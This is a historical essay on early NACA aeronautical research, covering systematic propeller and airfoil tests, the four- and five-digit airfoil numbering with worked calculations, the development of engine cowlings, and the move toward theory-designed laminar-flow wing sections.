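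In a 1979 case study of these tests, Walter Vincenti, a Stanford engineer turned historian, argued that engineers use parameter variation because it gives them figures for design when they have no adequate theory. Nobody in 1917 could calculate the flow round a twisted, rotating blade accurately enough to design one. With a grid of measurements, a designer could find the nearest propellers and interpolate between them. Even systematic model tests can be distorted by scale effect, and Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists a 1926 report in which Durand and Lesley compared theirs with propellers in flight.

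The results were also useful to theorists. The NACA's *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plotted the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. Over the range that matters in flight, the points fell on a straight line whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades.

The drawback is the number of models. Testing every combination of five features with three values each takes 243 propellers, so experimenters have to decide in advance which features are worth varying. For wings, Max Munk's theory helped them decide.

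### What thin-airfoil theory could predict

Kutta and Joukowski had started from a circle and transformed it mathematically into a shape resembling an airfoil. Hansen describes how Munk reversed the procedure in 1922, starting with any practical wing section and fitting the mathematics to it. Munk ignored friction and replaced the section with its camber line, the curve halfway between the upper and lower surfaces. For a thin section at a small angle, the lift coefficient is then

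C_L = 2π (α − α₀)

where α is the angle of attack in radians and α₀ is the angle at which the wing gives no lift. Only α₀ depends on the shape:

α₀ = −(1/π) ∫ y_c dx / [(1 − x) √(x(1 − x))]

Here x runs from 0 at the front edge to 1 at the back, and y_c is the height of the camber line, both as fractions of the chord. The denominator becomes small near the back edge, so a millimetre of camber at 90 per cent of the chord changes α₀ nine times as much as a millimetre at 10 per cent. A similar integral gives the pitching moment, the wing's tendency to turn its nose up or down.

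In *General Theory of Thin Wing Sections*, Munk applied the theory to elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch. He calculated that turning an elevator that takes up 20 to 40 per cent of the tail's chord should have 1.7 to 1.8 times the effect suggested by its share of the chord. Tests of flat models gave only about 1.3 times, but a test of a better-shaped tail gave 1.7. The theory was therefore a good guide for shapes that the air followed smoothly, but it overestimated the elevator's effect on poorly shaped tails.

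Like the earlier frictionless theories, Munk's theory could not predict drag or maximum lift. He admitted that it gave "no indication whatsoever of the practical value of the wing". A designer could use it to calculate how to balance an aeroplane with a given section, but not how slowly the aeroplane would land.

### The 27 M sections

Munk and Miller's *Model Tests with a Systematic Series of 27 Wing Sections* reported the first systematic series in the variable-density tunnel (VDT). They wanted to measure what the theory left out: the drag, the maximum lift and the lift at which the flow first became irregular. They limited the number of models by testing only camber lines for which the theory predicted almost no travel of the centre of pressure, because designers wanted little travel.

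Munk and Miller began with three symmetrical sections, M1, M2 and M3, that had the same form but different thicknesses. They bent each one along a camber line called "a", along "a" with its heights doubled, along another line called "b", and along combinations of "a" and "b", which made nine versions of each thickness. They tested all 27 sections at a pressure of about 20 atmospheres.

The best sections had a thickness of 8 to 12 per cent of the chord, a little camber and a slight S-shape, and the M6 was among the good ones. But sections whose centre of pressure hardly moved generally had a lower maximum lift. Every section in the series was of this kind, so the tests could not show how much lift a designer would gain by accepting a little more movement. The numbers used to name the sections, like those at Göttingen, did not describe their shapes.

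### Drawing a section from four digits

Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1935) widened the range in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, which the NACA first published in 1933, and gave each section a name that described its shape. They separated a section into a thickness form and a camber line. This suited designers because thickness mainly determines the room for the structure, while the camber line almost alone determines the pitching moment and the angle of zero lift.

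For the thickness form, they looked at successful sections such as the Göttingen 398 and the Clark Y. These turned out to be nearly identical once the NACA staff had straightened their camber lines and scaled them to the same thickness. The match was weaker evidence for a good shape than it seems, since Virginius Clark had taken the thickness of the Clark Y from the 398. Jacobs and colleagues fitted an equation to a similar form, with its greatest thickness at 30 per cent of the chord:

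±y_t = (t / 0.20) (0.29690 √x − 0.12600 x − 0.35160 x² + 0.28430 x³ − 0.10150 x⁴)

Here y_t is half the thickness at x, and t is the maximum thickness, all as fractions of the chord. The square root term makes the front edge round. Changing t makes the whole shape thicker or thinner in proportion. The radius of the front edge is 1.10t², so a section half as thick has a quarter of the radius.

The camber lines of existing sections varied much more. Jacobs and colleagues covered the range with two parabolas that meet at the highest point of the line. If the maximum camber is m and its position is p, then

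y_c = (m / p²) (2px − x²), in front of p

y_c = [m / (1 − p)²] (1 − 2p + 2px − x²), behind p

The four digits give m, p and t. NACA 2412 has a maximum camber of 2 per cent of the chord, located four-tenths of the chord from the front edge, and a maximum thickness of 12 per cent of the chord. Symmetrical sections, such as the 0012, begin with two zeros. Hansen traces the idea to the codes engineers used for the composition of steel alloys.

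To find the surfaces of the 2412 at 30 per cent of the chord, a draughtsman sets x = 0.30. The bracket in the thickness equation comes to 0.1000, and multiplying by 0.12/0.20 gives a half-thickness of 0.0600. The point is in front of p, so the camber is

y_c = (0.02 / 0.16) (0.24 − 0.09) = 0.0188

The draughtsman then measures the half-thickness along a line perpendicular to the camber line. At this point the camber line rises at only 1.4 degrees, so the two surfaces are almost directly above and below it:

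- upper surface, 0.0188 + 0.0600 = 0.0787, at x = 0.2985;
- lower surface, 0.0188 − 0.0600 = −0.0412, at x = 0.3015.

(The last digits reflect unrounded values.) On a wing with a 2-metre chord, the upper surface is 157 millimetres above the chord line and the lower surface is 82 millimetres below it. Repeating the calculation at other points gives the full outline, and any workshop using the same four digits will get the same shape.

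### How Langley tested the family

The full scheme had seven thicknesses from 6 to 25 per cent, cambers of 0, 2, 4 and 6 per cent, and six positions for the maximum camber. This gives 133 combinations, because symmetrical sections have no camber to position. Langley built 68 of them. The staff tested a range of thicknesses on the camber lines that peaked at 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the chord, but tested the more extreme lines only at a thickness of 12 per cent. They also added ten sections with other changes, such as a sharper or blunter front edge, bringing the total to 78.

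Engineers at Langley had drawn up the airfoil family and its numbering by 1929, according to NASA's *NACA Airfoils*, but the published measurements were made between April 1931 and February 1932, after the last rebuilding of the variable-density tunnel. The staff measured lift, drag and pitching moment on the tunnel's usual 5-by-30-inch models at a pressure of about 20 atmospheres. The Reynolds number was about 3 million, roughly that of a medium-sized aeroplane near its stalling speed.

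The order of the tests mattered because the equipment could change over ten months. The staff tested sections with the same camber line but different thicknesses one after another. Then they tested all the sections that were 12 per cent thick as a group to find the effect of camber. They also retested one airfoil about 25 times during the programme to check whether its results had drifted.

Hard particles in the tunnel's air pitted the front edges of the models and caused errors, so the staff inspected the models more carefully and repeated many of the early tests, including those of all the symmetrical sections. They estimated that the remaining accidental error in the drag coefficient at zero lift was no more than 0.0006. Repeating a test could not reveal the errors from turbulence and support struts described in the previous section.

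### What thickness and camber did

These results show the main effects. The minimum drag coefficient is for profile drag, and a negative moment coefficient means the wing tends to pitch nose-down.

| Section | Maximum lift coefficient | Minimum drag coefficient | Moment coefficient at zero lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0006 | 0.88 | 0.0065 | −0.002 |
| 0012 | 1.53 | 0.0083 | −0.002 |
| 0018 | 1.49 | 0.0108 | −0.002 |
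| 2412 | 1.62 | 0.0085 | −0.044 |
| 4412 | 1.65 | 0.0092 | −0.089 |
| 6412 | 1.67 | 0.0104 | −0.132 |
| 6212 | 1.75 | 0.0101 | −0.087 |
| 6712 | 1.95 | 0.0126 | −0.206 |

The first three rows contradict the old preference for thin wings. Doubling the thickness of the 0006 to 12 per cent raises its maximum lift by almost three-quarters, while a further increase to 18 per cent reduces it slightly. Most cambered sections gave their highest lift at thicknesses of 9 to 12 per cent.

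The thinnest section, the 0006, may have done so badly mainly because of its sharp front edge. When the staff gave a supplementary 12 per cent section the same edge, with a radius of 0.4 per cent of the chord instead of 1.58, its maximum lift coefficient fell from 1.53 to 1.03. That drop is about three-quarters of the difference between the 0012 and the 0006, though the comparison is rough because the change also altered the rest of the profile slightly. The result gave designers and workshops reason to take care with the front edge of a thin wing.

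For drag, Jacobs and colleagues gave a working formula:

minimum C_D = 0.0056 + 0.01t + 0.1t² + k

where k is a small addition for camber. For the 0012 it gives 0.0082, against a measured 0.0083. But the formula includes the strut error that Jacobs and Abbott corrected in 1939, so it overstates how fast drag rises with thickness.

Camber added little to maximum lift. The 6412 had three times the pitching moment of the 2412, but its maximum lift coefficient was only 0.05 higher. The gain disappeared in thick sections; at 21 per cent thickness, the symmetrical section reached 1.38 and the one with 2 per cent camber reached 1.35. Moderately thick sections with little camber were the most likely to lose lift suddenly at the stall, and designers could see this in the records of lift against angle of attack before an aircraft flew.

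Jacobs and colleagues compared the measurements with thin-airfoil theory wherever they could. The slope of the lift curve was between 81 and 95 per cent of the theoretical 2π, falling as thickness increased. The angle of zero lift was 75 to 100 per cent of the theoretical value, and the moment 64 to 87 per cent. For the 2412, the theoretical angle was −2.08 degrees and the moment coefficient −0.053, compared with measured values of −1.8 degrees and −0.044. Since the theory followed most of the trends and generally overestimated the values, engineers could use it for other camber lines and reduce the answers somewhat. An appendix included a table for working out the integrals graphically.

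Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* discusses a later NACA study of the same kind, on wings at supersonic speeds. He contrasts the engineer's use of theory with the scientist's use of it to understand the physical world. A designer can work with a theory that is 20 per cent out if someone has measured the size and direction of the error.

### Choosing a section

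The published results included curves for every section and one large table for comparing them. Each entry also gave the depth of the section at 15 and 65 per cent of the chord, about where a builder might put the front and rear spars, so a designer could consider aerodynamics and structure together.

Take the aircraft from the earlier examples, with a mass of 1,000 kilograms, a wing area of 20 square metres and a chord of 2 metres. Suppose that its designer is thinking of the 2412 and wonders whether more camber or more thickness would be better. Treating the section figures as figures for the whole wing gives this comparison:

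| | 2412 | 4412 | 2415 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum lift coefficient | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Stalling speed | 22.2 m/s | 22.0 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Minimum drag coefficient | 0.0085 | 0.0092 | 0.0099 |
| Profile drag at 60 m/s | 375 N | 406 N | 437 N |
| Nose-down moment at 60 m/s | 3,900 N·m | 7,900 N·m | 3,500 N·m |
| Depth at 15 per cent of chord | 21.4 cm | 21.5 cm | 26.8 cm |

Compared with the 2412, the 4412 lowers the stalling speed by less than 1 per cent but doubles the nose-down moment. With a tail 5 metres behind the centre of gravity, the tailplane would have to push down with about 800 newtons more, and the wing would have to carry that extra load, equal to 8 per cent of the aircraft's weight. The drag coefficients differ by only 0.0007, hardly more than the possible error, so drag should count for little in the choice. The smaller moment is therefore the main reason to choose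 the 2412. This reason would be weaker on a slower aeroplane, because the moment falls with the square of the speed.

The choice between the 2412 and the 2415 depends on the structure. The thicker 2415 makes the front spar a quarter deeper, which reduces the forces in its top and bottom by a fifth for the same bending load. It also raises the landing speed by half a metre per second and requires about 5 more horsepower at 60 metres per second, or somewhat less after the 1939 corrections. A builder using external struts would probably choose the 2412, but one who wanted to do without struts might accept the 2415's higher landing speed and drag.

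Jacobs and colleagues offered the ratio of maximum lift to minimum drag as a rough measure of merit, but warned that no single number could express a section's efficiency. The ratio is 190 for the 2412, 179 for the 4412 and 156 for the 2415, but it doesn't account for the deeper spar that the thicker 2415 has room for.

### Five digits

The trends also suggested where to look for better sections. Among the sections with 6 per cent camber, moving the highest point back to 70 per cent of the chord gave a maximum lift of 1.95 but also the largest moment. Moving it forward to 20 per cent raised the lift less, to 1.75, but reduced the moment by a third compared with the 6412. Designers wanted both higher lift and a smaller moment, so the obvious next step was to try a camber line that peaked even farther forward.

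An alternative was to turn up the rear of the camber line, which pushes the tail of the section down and counteracts the moment. When Jacobs and colleagues tried this on a section with the same camber and thickness as the 2412, it almost eliminated the moment but lowered the maximum lift from 1.62 to 1.47.

The NACA's next family, whose best-known member is the 23012, put the maximum camber unusually far forward. The first digit means a camber of about 2 per cent, and the last two mean a thickness of 12 per cent. The second digit gives the position of the maximum camber in twentieths of the chord, so the 3 means 15 per cent, which whole tenths could not express. The third digit is 0 if the camber line runs straight towards the back edge and 1 if it turns upwards there. Engineers could add two digits after a dash, as in 23012-64, to show a different front-edge radius or position of maximum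 thickness.

The 23012 combined high maximum lift with a small pitching moment. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airfoils* lists the Beechcraft Bonanza, a light aeroplane, among the aircraft that used this airfoil, and says the designers of the DC-3 airliner, the B-17 bomber and the P-38 fighter relied on the 1933 results. Manufacturers were still using the 2412 on some light aeroplanes more than fifty years later.

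### Why the catalogue mattered as much as its best section

These aircraft needed different wings, because the designers of an airliner, a heavy bomber and a fast fighter can accept different amounts of drag, structural weight and landing speed. A laboratory that published only its best section would have helped only the designers whose requirements matched its own. Data on the poor sections were useful too, because a designer considering a 6 per cent thick wing could see, without ordering a test, how much lift it would lose. Jacobs and colleagues expected the results to eliminate much routine testing.

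Because the sections were related, designers could also interpolate between them. Someone who wanted a thickness of 13.5 per cent could draw the shape from the equations and estimate its performance from the results for the 12 and 15 per cent sections. The family was also convenient for tapered wings, which are usually thicker near the fuselage than at the tips. A wing that changes from 2415 at the root to 2409 at the tip keeps the same camber line, and both sections have a measured zero-lift angle of −1.7 degrees. With two unrelated sections, the builder might have had to twist the wing to align their zero-lift angles.

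Louden had found that the exact shape of the Clark Y could vary between laboratories. The NACA's numbering removed this uncertainty. "NACA 2412" specified a set of coordinates, so a manufacturer, a model-maker and a foreign laboratory could all work on the same section without exchanging drawings. The numbering also made the results easier to remember. Hansen observes that an engineer who heard the number could picture the section, and compares choosing from the range to picking furniture from a catalogue.

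A common format was useful only as long as the NACA kept using it. *Aerodynamic characteristics of a large number of airfoils* (Pinkerton and Greenberg, 1938) put results for miscellaneous sections from the variable-density tunnel into a comparable form and included a table of the 78 related sections. Together with another report, it covered the airfoils tested in the tunnel since the start of 1931. A designer could then compare a section from outside the family with one inside it, under the same conditions and in the same coefficients.

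However, systematically varying camber and thickness in the four-digit family could not show whether a different thickness form would have less drag. Every main member had its greatest thickness at 30 per cent of the chord, because the staff had copied that feature from sections that already worked. The laminar-flow sections that Langley later designed with the help of theory put the thickest point farther back.

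### The 1945 summary

By the end of the Second World War, the NACA had several airfoil families and a large stock of newer measurements. *Summary of airfoil data* (Abbott, von Doenhoff and Stivers, 1945) brought them together. The NACA first issued it as a confidential report in March 1945, with 358 pages of plates.

Abbott and colleagues grouped the supplementary data into thickness forms, camber lines, coordinates, aerodynamic characteristics and predicted critical Mach numbers. A critical Mach number is the flight speed, as a fraction of the speed of sound, at which air first reaches the speed of sound somewhere on the wing. Designers needed it because aircraft had become much faster since 1933.

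The separate tables for thickness and camber let engineers calculate pressures as well as draw shapes. For a given point on the surface, an engineer looked up how much the thickness form sped up the air, added or subtracted the effects of camber and angle of attack, and converted the total into a pressure. The method gave approximate pressure distributions for both the old four- and five-digit sections and the new ones. Engineers designing a wing's skin and ribs could use these to estimate how the load varied from front to back.

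Abbott and von Doenhoff turned the material into a textbook, *Theory of Wing Sections* (Abbott and Doenhoff, 1949). In the preface to a reprint ten years later, they wrote that the NACA sections and their derivatives were still the ones designers used most. As recently as 2022, Carmichael recalculated the coordinates by computer and published them, along with the program, in *Recomputed Tables of Coordinates of NACA Airfoil Profiles, Meanlines, and Sections*.

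## When was systematic testing not enough without theory?

When Langley planned its airfoil families, the staff already knew from Max Munk's theory which features of a wing section were worth varying. They had no such guide in 1927, when they began testing covers for aircraft engines. They made rapid progress by trial and error until their results stopped making sense. In the 1930s they also wanted wings with much less friction, and could not have found them by testing more shapes in the variable-density tunnel (VDT).

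### The revolt against Munk

Langley lost Munk, its leading theorist, just as the engine work was starting. He had become chief of aerodynamics, and Hansen describes him as an autocratic manager who treated the engineers like graduate students and made some of them attend a seminar. In early 1927 all the section heads in the Aerodynamics Division resigned in protest. Henry Reid, the engineer-in-charge, tried to make Munk an adviser instead. Munk refused and left the NACA, and the section heads went back to work.

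Part of the quarrel was about method. Fred Weick, who was building a tunnel for full-size propellers, disagreed with Munk over the coefficients for propeller-blade sections. Munk wanted to define them like wing coefficients, which was more elegant, while Weick wanted figures that designers could apply easily. Munk said that nobody would dare oppose the two men if they agreed, and that they should agree on his version. Weick gave way in the meeting but kept using the simpler coefficients. An earlier engineer-in-charge, Leigh Griffith, had told Washington that theoreticians should not criticise reports of laboratory results, because their viewpoint differed so much from that of laboratory staff.

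But Munk's manner and American hostility to Germans after the war would have caused trouble whatever the subject, so the revolt is weak evidence that Langley's engineers rejected theory itself. Hansen thinks basic theoretical work declined there for a while, but that the overall quality of the research rose in the 1930s.

### Ten ways to cover an engine

A radial engine has its cylinders arranged round the crankshaft like the spokes of a wheel, and passing air carries the heat away from thin metal fins on each cylinder. The US Navy preferred these engines because hard landings on aircraft carriers cracked the radiators of liquid-cooled ones. However, the cylinders stuck out into the wind and caused a lot of drag. In June 1926 the navy asked the NACA how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over them before the engine overheated. Aircraft manufacturers made similar requests at a Langley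 conference on 24 May 1927, according to Weick (1928), in *Drag and Cooling with Various Forms of Cowling for a "Whirlwind" Engine*. (Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, dates the question to the previous year's conference.)

Weick's new Propeller Research Tunnel had an air stream 20 feet across that reached 110 miles an hour, so the staff could test a real engine in a full-size fuselage with the propeller turning. Nobody could calculate the flow through a hot engine, so Weick used parameter variation. The plan included ten cowlings, seven for a closed-cabin fuselage and three for an open-cockpit one, ranging from a bare engine to complete enclosure. The staff measured temperatures at 69 points on a 200-horsepower Wright Whirlwind engine and altered each cowling until the engine cooled about as well as it did without one.

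Cowling no. 10, which enclosed the engine completely, needed the most alteration. Air entered through a hole in the nose, flowed past the cylinders and left through a ring-shaped slot behind them. In an early test the engine got so hot that a small hole opened in one cylinder head. The staff widened the slot, moved it back, and enlarged the nose hole from 24 to 28 inches. They cut away metal in front of the magnetos, which supplied the ignition sparks and were blocking the air to four cylinders, and added deflectors to turn the air towards the hottest parts. Eventually the cylinder heads ran at about the same temperature as on the bare engine. The barrels ran about 60°F hotter, which Weick considered acceptable.

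These are the drag figures for the cabin fuselage and engine at 100 miles an hour, with each cowling in a form that cooled properly:

| Cowling | Drag | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No. 4, bare engine | 125 lb | – |
| No. 5, nearly half of each cylinder covered | 119 lb | 6 lb |
| No. 7, most of each cylinder covered | 111 lb | 14 lb |
| No. 8, like no. 7 with a cover over the propeller hub | 106 lb | 19 lb |
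| No. 10, complete enclosure | about 76 lb | about 49 lb |

The last row is calculated from Weick's statement that no. 10 reduced the drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling, assuming that was no. 8. Before the changes for cooling, no. 10 had a drag of only 64 pounds, so cooling added a lot of drag. Hansen writes that the cowling reduced drag "by a factor of almost three", but drag fell by about two-fifths, and the factor of 2.6 compares the reductions from the two cowlings.

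Langley then fitted the cowling to a Curtiss Hawk, a small army biplane with the same type of engine, and its top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles an hour. The power needed to overcome drag is drag multiplied by speed:

P = D V = ½ ρ V³ S C_D

If the power is the same in both flights, the drag coefficient is proportional to 1/V³. The ratio (118/137)³ is 0.64, so the total drag coefficient fell by roughly 36 per cent. This reduction is smaller than "almost threefold" suggests because it is for the whole aeroplane, including the wings, tail and wheels, which the cowling did not improve.

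Even so, 36 per cent is a surprisingly large reduction for a complete aeroplane, partly explained by the Hawk's small fuselage. In later tunnel tests, the advantage of the complete cowling over a conventional one was more than twice as great on an open-cockpit fuselage as on a larger cabin fuselage. The figure is probably also too high because it assumes equal power. The propeller's blade angle was fixed in flight, so at a higher airspeed the engine could turn faster and deliver more power.

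The National Aeronautic Association gave the NACA its Collier Trophy for the greatest achievement in American aviation in 1929. Corneliussen notes in *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* that several observers think the prize could just as well have gone to Weick's tunnel. They have a point, because the staff found the solution by altering a running, full-scale engine until it cooled.

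### Nacelles and the Townend ring

The cowling worked better on some aircraft than on others. In 1929 Langley fitted it to all three engines of a Fokker transport. The cowling on the nose engine gave about the expected gain, but those on the two engines under the wings gave none. Each of these two engines sat in a streamlined housing, called a nacelle, slightly below the wing. The gap between the wing and the nacelle widened towards the rear too quickly for the air to follow the surfaces smoothly. Filling the gap helped only a little.

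Weick planned another systematic series of tests, with a model nacelle in 21 positions above, below and inside the front of the wing. The best position was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. An uncowled engine there spoiled the wing's maximum lift, while a cowled one could slightly increase it. Designers of large aircraft could use this result immediately, and after 1932 nearly all American transports and bombers with radial engines on the wings followed it. Parameter variation suited the problem well because designers needed to know where to put the nacelle, and they could learn that from tests of a grid of positions without a theory of the flow between nacelle and wing.

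In Britain, Hubert Townend of the National Physical Laboratory had developed a simpler cover, a narrow ring round the cylinders. The laboratory published the work just before the NACA's cowling reports came out, and neither group seems to have known about the other at first. Patent lawsuits followed. George Lewis, the NACA's research director, urged the manufacturer Glenn Martin to replace the Townend rings on the B-10 bomber with NACA cowlings. Martin did so, and Hansen credits the change with raising the bomber's top speed from 195 to 225 miles an hour.

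At equal power that would mean a 35 per cent lower drag coefficient, about the same as on the Hawk. But the Townend ring had already removed some of the engines' drag, so other changes to the bomber probably contributed. The Hawk is better evidence for the cowling, though it doesn't settle how the cowling compared with the ring.

### Contradictory results

By 1931 many manufacturers were adopting the NACA cowling and running into problems that Weick's tests could not explain. Some enlarged the exit to get more cooling air and lost most of the reduction in drag. New engines with two rows of cylinders, one behind the other, were harder to cool. Langley responded with a three-part programme. One group varied the fins on the cylinders, another tested small models of cowlings with different openings, and their findings were to be checked at full scale in the Propeller Research Tunnel.

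The full-scale tests went wrong soon after they started in 1933. The tunnel could reach only the climbing speed of the engine being tested, a borrowed Pratt & Whitney Wasp. The baffles, metal plates meant to guide air round the cylinders, fitted too loosely for careful work. The drag measurements also contained anomalies that nobody at the laboratory could explain. In 1934 an industry engineer described a general suspicion that something "mysterious or unpredictable" governed how well cowlings worked.

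Weick's method had produced a good cowling, but the staff did not know why it worked. They had changed the nose opening, the slot and the deflectors one after another and watched the temperatures and total drag. When another engine behaved differently, they could not tell whether the cause was the airflow inside the cowling or outside it.

Theodore Theodorsen, a Norwegian engineer and physicist, headed Langley's small Physical Research Division and sat on the committee that reviewed a draft report on the tests. He suspected that the blunt rear end of the nacelle was causing the drag anomalies, and proposed a new programme to measure the flow itself. Reid transferred most of the cowling work to Theodorsen's division.

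### The cowling as a pump

Theodorsen, Brevoort and Stickle, in *Full-Scale Tests of N.A.C.A. Cowlings*, separated two jobs that earlier tests had mixed together. A cowling has to enclose the engine with little drag, and it has to pump air through the engine. To find the drag of the enclosure alone, D₀, they tested a cowling with no opening. The rest of the drag, D − D₀, was the price of cooling. If Q is the volume of air flowing through the engine each second and Δp is the pressure it loses on the way, the efficiency of the pump is

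η = Q Δp / [(D − D₀) V]

This measure is the useful work done on the cooling air divided by the work used to produce it. With it, a designer could tell when two cowlings with the same total drag had different faults, and see which part of each to change.

They also described the engine's resistance to the flow by a single number, its "conductivity" K. It is the size of the stream of air that gets through, as a fraction of the nacelle's frontal area, when the pressure lost in the engine equals q, or ½ρV². Tight baffles gave a K of 0.0424, loose ones 0.0909, and an engine without baffles about 0.5. The air also has to pass through the exit, whose area is a fraction K₂ of the frontal area F. The two obstacles add up like electrical resistances in series:

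ΔP / q = (Q / FV)² (1/K² + 1/K₂²)

Here ΔP is the total pressure difference between the front of the cowling and the exit, usually between 1 and 1.3 times q. If it is 1.1 times q, the equation shows what happens when a designer doubles the exit from 15 to 30 per cent of the frontal area:

| Engine | Airflow Q/FV with the smaller exit | With the larger exit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight baffles | 0.043 | 0.044 | 3% |
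| Loose baffles | 0.082 | 0.091 | 12% |
| No baffles | 0.151 | 0.270 | 79% |

With tight baffles, almost all the resistance to airflow is in the engine, so a larger exit hardly increases the flow. Without baffles, the exit controls the flow, though much of the air passes between the cylinders and does little cooling. Enlarging the exit could therefore have very different effects on two engines, and engineers who didn't know each engine's conductivity would have found the results contradictory.

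The analysis also shows why a good cowling needs an adjustable exit. With a fixed opening, doubling the speed doubles the volume of air and quadruples the pressure, so the power used for cooling rises eightfold. An exit large enough to cool the engine in a slow climb lets through far too much air at top speed. Theodorsen and colleagues called earlier designs of the cowling's nose "quite haphazard". They treated its rim as the front edge of an airfoil, sensitive to the angle at which the air meets it.

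They still relied heavily on experiments, but they now knew which quantities to measure. Their model had a dummy engine with one electrically heated cylinder and an electric motor to turn the propeller, which avoided the unsteadiness of a petrol engine. More than 100 tubes measured pressures inside and outside the cowling. They varied the parts systematically, trying over a dozen noses and about a dozen rear sections.

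The new cowlings had about the same external drag as the old ones but much less internal drag, so total drag fell considerably. The programme also confirmed that a well-baffled engine inside a cowling could run cooler than a bare one. Hansen concludes that the work might have stayed stuck without Theodorsen or someone of similar ability. But Vought engineers had independently found that the early cowlings cooled engines by forcing far too much air through them. Industry might eventually have solved the problem, though perhaps without a general method that other firms could use.

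### Why a smoother flow was worth so much

In 1936 Jacobs, the head of the VDT section, told manufacturers that the next large reduction in drag would have to come from the boundary layer. A laminar layer moves over the surface in smooth sheets. In a turbulent layer, eddies keep bringing faster air down to the surface, which increases friction.

The table uses the standard formulas for a smooth flat plate to estimate the friction drag on both sides of the example aircraft's wing at 60 metres a second. The wing has a 2-metre chord and an area of 20 square metres. The estimates leave out the wing's thickness and all other kinds of drag.

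| Part of the chord with laminar flow | Friction drag | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 274 N | – |
| First 5 per cent | 259 N | 5% |
| First 25 per cent | 207 N | 24% |
| First 50 per cent | 149 N | 46% |

In 1930 Jacobs had hoped that systematic tests of different wing sections would show how to keep the flow laminar for longer. By 1935 he knew that the VDT's air was too turbulent for this. A section that would have had laminar flow in the open air could look no better in the tunnel than an ordinary one. Testing a grid of a thousand sections there would not have solved the problem.

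The VDT staff built a small tunnel with very smooth air and used smoke to make the flow visible. They concluded that surface roughness and pressure distribution were two critical causes of the change to turbulence. In the autumn of 1935 Jacobs visited Cambridge, where the physicist Geoffrey Taylor explained a new theory of how pressure could trigger the change. Melville Jones, the professor of aeronautical engineering, described flight tests of very smooth wings. Much of the air over the front of these wings had stayed laminar, mostly where the pressure was falling.

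Air speeds up as its pressure falls. Relative to the undisturbed air, and in units of q, the pressure at a point on the wing is

C_p = 1 − (v/V)²

where v is the local speed just outside the boundary layer. If the air accelerates from 1.1 to 1.2 times the flight speed, the coefficient drops from −0.21 to −0.44. On ordinary sections the pressure reaches its lowest value well forward and then rises. Jacobs wanted a section on which it kept falling much farther back.

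Theodorsen had already published a way to calculate the pressures on a given airfoil section in 1931. His method transforms the section into a slightly bumpy circle, then uses a rapidly converging series to turn that into a true circle. Since the flow around a circle is known, the engineer can work back to the speed and pressure at each point on the airfoil. The theory is accurate as long as the flow does not break away from the surface. Unlike Munk's thin-airfoil theory, it uses the section's actual thickness and outline, which a designer of laminar wings had to control.

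### A dispute over a wind tunnel

In April 1935 Jacobs formally asked for a new pressurised tunnel with a very smooth air stream. Theodorsen opposed it. Hansen quotes Theodorsen's view that variable-density tunnels "have outlived themselves" and had led to no fundamental discoveries. Theodorsen thought turbulence in them was unavoidable and airfoil testing was no longer needed, except perhaps for boundary-layer questions that theorists could answer better. He complained that the staff tested many airfoils with too little regard for theory. In the introduction to his 1931 paper he had warned that laboratories tend to produce more results than theorists can digest or industry can apply.

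This was a reasonable criticism of the cowling programme, which had stalled for just that reason. Corneliussen mentions a more general complaint that the NACA's engineers let their wind tunnels determine their research, which the historian Alex Roland called "tunnel vision". But in this case Jacobs was asking for a tunnel because he had a particular physical question that he could not answer with any existing tunnel.

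Reid turned the proposal down in May, and Lewis agreed. Other expensive tunnels also needed funding, and few people outside the laboratory understood why smooth air mattered. Jacobs kept asking, and in May 1937 headquarters approved an "icing tunnel" instead. Ice had caused several well-publicised airliner crashes, and Lewis believed Congress would pay for research on it.

Langley never intended to do much icing work in the tunnel. Members of a high-school football team insulated the walls with stuffing from old navy life jackets, and blocks of dry ice cooled an open tank of antifreeze. On a hot day in 1938 the staff managed to form some ice on a wing and tested a way to prevent it with engine heat. After a few such experiments they converted the tunnel for low-turbulence research. It became the prototype for a larger, pressurised tunnel that Langley built between 1939 and 1941.

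### Running the theory backwards

Theodorsen's method calculated the pressures on a given shape. Jacobs needed the reverse, a way to choose the pressures and find the shape that would produce them. He spent several days at home working on the problem with Robert Jones, a colleague who had taken Munk's classes at a Washington university. Jones tried an extension based on Munk's thin-airfoil theory, but it was not accurate enough. Julian Allen, another member of the VDT section, found a method for thin sections, but it failed near the front edge, where small errors in pressure mattered a great deal.

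One of the VDT staff later recalled that when they asked Theodorsen's division for help, the division called their question mathematical nonsense. Theodorsen showed that the answers were likely to be impossible shapes, such as figures of eight. The difficulty was real, because not every set of pressures belongs to a wing that someone can build. But Jacobs didn't need a solution for every set, only some usable shapes with falling pressure.

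He later said he modelled the solution on Newton's way of finding a square root. To find the root of 2, one guesses 1.5, divides 2 by the guess to get 1.333, and averages the two to get 1.417. Repeating the step gives 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Similarly, the staff began with a known section, made a small change to a function in Theodorsen's transformation, and used the result to choose the next change, until they reached a shape with falling pressure over most of its surface. Hansen dates the breakthrough to the spring of 1938 but cautions that it may have been a gradual refinement.

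In the new tunnel, the first model had about half the drag of a conventional section. The staff then learned from tests on the early laminar families which characteristics they wanted. The calculations were still too rough near the front edge to yield practical wings. Theodorsen himself eventually helped to improve the method, and a better family, the 6-series, followed.

The numbering of the 6-series shows how far the approach had changed. In NACA 65,3-218, the 5 means that the lowest pressure on the basic symmetrical shape is halfway along the chord. The 3 means that the pressure falls favourably on both surfaces at lift coefficients within 0.3 of the design value, and the 2 gives that value as 0.2. Only the last two digits, for a thickness of 18 per cent, describe the geometry directly. With the four-digit family, designers chose a camber and looked up its effects, whereas with the 6-series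 they could start with the lift coefficient for cruising and choose a section with low drag at that coefficient.

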